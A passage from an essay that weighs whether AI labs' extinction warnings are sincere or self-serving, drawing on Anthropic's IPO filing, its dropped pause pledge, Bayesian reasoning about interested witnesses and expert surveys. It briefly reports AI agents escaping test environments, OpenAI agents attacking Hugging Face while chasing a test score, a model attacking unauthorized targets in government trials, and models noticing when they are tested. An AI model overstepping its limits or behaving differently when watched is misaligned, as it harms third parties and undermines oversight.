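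OpenAI held back a new model in September after it did poorly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company wouldn't go public while the risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Both decisions were costly. But OpenAI's agents had recently attacked another company, and a second attack might have cost more than the delay, so a firm that cared only about lawsuits could have made the same choices.

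### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic may have dropped its promise to stop because it feared handing the lead to a less careful lab, but it also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. Such a promise is mainly valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped it as that became a real prospect. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

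Anthropic has also kept releasing models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) notes that a new version of its Opus model came out ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". The company didn't disclose there how much it spends on safety, but it has said separately that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. That is a small share for a company that warns about extinction, although some safety work needs little computing.

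### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that its models may notice when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

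These passages are weaker evidence of sincerity than they look. Shareholders can sue a company that hides a serious risk, and companies commonly list many risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic (2026) had confidentially submitted its first draft of the filing on 1 June, three months before Amodei's essay. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that Amodei could hardly have denied the dangers in September with such a document on file.

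Zvi Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint on his blog, thezvi. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he said that the company played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible. If he is right, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers didn't think warnings about extinction would help sell shares.

The prospectus says that the rules Anthropic supports could "increase our compliance burdens" or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". The capture theory predicts the opposite. However, these warnings come from the section where companies list what might go wrong for them, so Anthropic was unlikely to mention there that a rule might hurt its rivals more.

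Two other passages give Anthropic ordinary business reasons to want rules for everyone, and neither reason requires it to shut anyone out. In one, Anthropic worries that regulators will use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". A law like SB 53, which makes its large competitors disclose as well, reduces that disadvantage. In the other, it warns that a serious accident at any lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, so it gains if other labs are careful.

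Speaking out can also hurt a lab. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views might bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff. The company said it expected to keep campaigning anyway.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could survive one slow year, but several would be much harder. That gives it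 a strong reason to keep releasing models.

Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't force them to release a model early or to keep the promise. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), an opinion column, recalls that Google went public with the motto "Don't be evil" and that regulators accused it seven years later of deceiving users about privacy.

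### How belief and interest fit together

The labs can be both sincere and self-interested. Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs such models to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises the interview). If so, safety research helps pay for itself. Amodei also says many of Anthropic's recruits chose it for its responsible practices, so its safety work helps with hiring too.

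Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good makes the two even harder to separate. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other labs copy Anthropic's safety practices, and says this "works better if you are the leading company". Someone who believes that will tend to see anything that keeps Anthropic ahead as good for humanity, including a new release, a record share sale or a law that suits Anthropic. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Outsiders learn most about his priorities when safety conflicts with staying ahead, as it did over the pledge and the training delay, and those two cases suggest different priorities.

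Some critics accept that the labs' fear is sincere but still object. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's employees worry about AI, but calls the company hypocritical because its example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build the technology.

Sincerity doesn't make a rule good. Yandle's Baptists sincerely opposed drinking, but the Sunday closing laws they supported made money for bootleggers. A sincere lab may also ask for too little. Mowshowitz fears an AI catastrophe himself, but he rejected Anthropic's leaked draft bill, and the company's explanation didn't change his mind. He argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) that a company that circulates a bill is already showing what compromise it would accept. A selfish request can also produce a good rule. The big meat packers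 wanted federal inspection partly to sell more abroad, but it also gave Americans inspected meat.

### What a motive can tell us

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the evidence, is the genetic fallacy. Smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire, but fires are still dangerous, and likewise Anthropic's profits don't show that AI is safe.

Motives do matter when people can't check the evidence themselves and have to decide how far to trust a witness. A warning is informative if the witness would be much more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to the danger beforehand, *a* the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and *b* the chance of a warning if it isn't. After hearing the warning, the probability should be

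*p* × *a* / [*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*]

Suppose someone starts at 10%. For a lab that gains from fear, *a* might be 90% and *b* 60%. The result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The numbers are made up, but they show how much the witness matters:

| Witness | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from fear | 90% | 60% | 14% |
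| Gains nothing | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A warning from someone who stands to benefit from giving it is still evidence of danger, though only weak evidence. Someone who becomes less worried because Amodei is worried has made a mistake, unless labs are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is.

Many sincere people may belong in the last row. A founder who started a company out of fear of AI might keep warning about it whatever the evidence showed. We would learn more from a founder who had changed his mind in both directions, even if he was less passionate.

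Reassurances from people with a financial stake deserve the same discount. Suppose an executive who profits when people think AI is safe says it is safe 90% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it isn't. Hearing him say so should lower our estimate of the chance that AI is unsafe from 10% to about 7%. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has compared AI to a microwave oven, and his comparison should change our estimate about as little as a lab's warning does.

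### Witnesses with less to gain

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no lab to promote. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%. Yoshua Bengio never ran a frontier lab, but he is no longer completely disinterested. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and its donors include Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic. Even so, both men would probably have earned far more by saying nothing and joining a lab.

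*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger is considerably more worried than the typical researcher was in 2023, giving more than 10% for the next decade alone.

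Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a 3% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and generalists with excellent forecasting records gave 0.38%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers when AGI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. That is much later than the labs expect, though the institute thinks its experts have been underestimating progress.

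Government testers have less reason than the labs to help sell AI. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported on the British institute's trials of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model attacked unauthorized targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The institute isn't perfectly independent, since it relies on labs for access and on ministers for its budget, but it has no shares to sell.

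The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as marketing. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes AI agents repeatedly breaking out of test environments from July onwards. In the best-known case, Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A company staging a scare would be unlikely to let the victim announce it first.

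The tests and incidents support part of what the labs say. They show that AI agents can find and exploit real software flaws, and that developers can't always keep those agents within set limits. They don't show that AI could kill everyone or that it might happen soon. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to do well on a test. People who expect worse from more capable agents are extrapolating, which may or may not be reasonable.

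People with no financial interest may still rely on the same evidence as the labs. Hinton, Bengio and the researchers in the survey read many of the same papers, and much of the research on how the newest models misbehave comes from the labs, so their agreement should count for less than if each had reached the conclusion alone. Their warnings also can't settle which law to pass. A 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of regulation, but Congress would still have to choose between licences, audits and liability.

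### Crying capture to avoid regulation

Some supporters of regulation say that companies and investors who would profit from having no rules allege regulatory capture to defeat the rules. They call this "reverse regulatory capture". This accusation also concerns motive, influence and effect, so it needs the same proof.

Many of the critics of 2023 had money in AI, as did David Sacks, so a motive is again easy to find. Rejecting their argument on that ground would again be the genetic fallacy. An investor in start-ups can gain from light regulation and still be right that a six-month wait for a licence would ruin some of them.

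An accusation of regulatory capture is more informative if the accuser wouldn't make it about every rule. Marc Andreessen warned of a government-protected cartel in 2023, when OpenAI was asking for licensing. Sacks made much the same charge in 2025 after California passed SB 53, which requires no licence. If each man would call both measures capture, their accusations do little to help us judge either one. Andrew Ng's criticism is more useful because he opposed licensing but accepted rules on particular uses of AI.

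Some of the accusers are probably sincere as well. Yann LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before anyone proposed licensing AI models, although he already worked for Facebook.

It is harder to show that the accusation of regulatory capture has changed policy. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier safety laws after the accusation had become common. Governor Newsom did veto SB 1047, but one of his reasons was that it left out smaller models, an objection that someone worried about start-ups would be unlikely to raise. The best evidence that the accusation has changed policy is the leaked draft of the December 2025 executive order, which reportedly repeated it, but the White House had opposed state laws for months before Sacks made the accusation.
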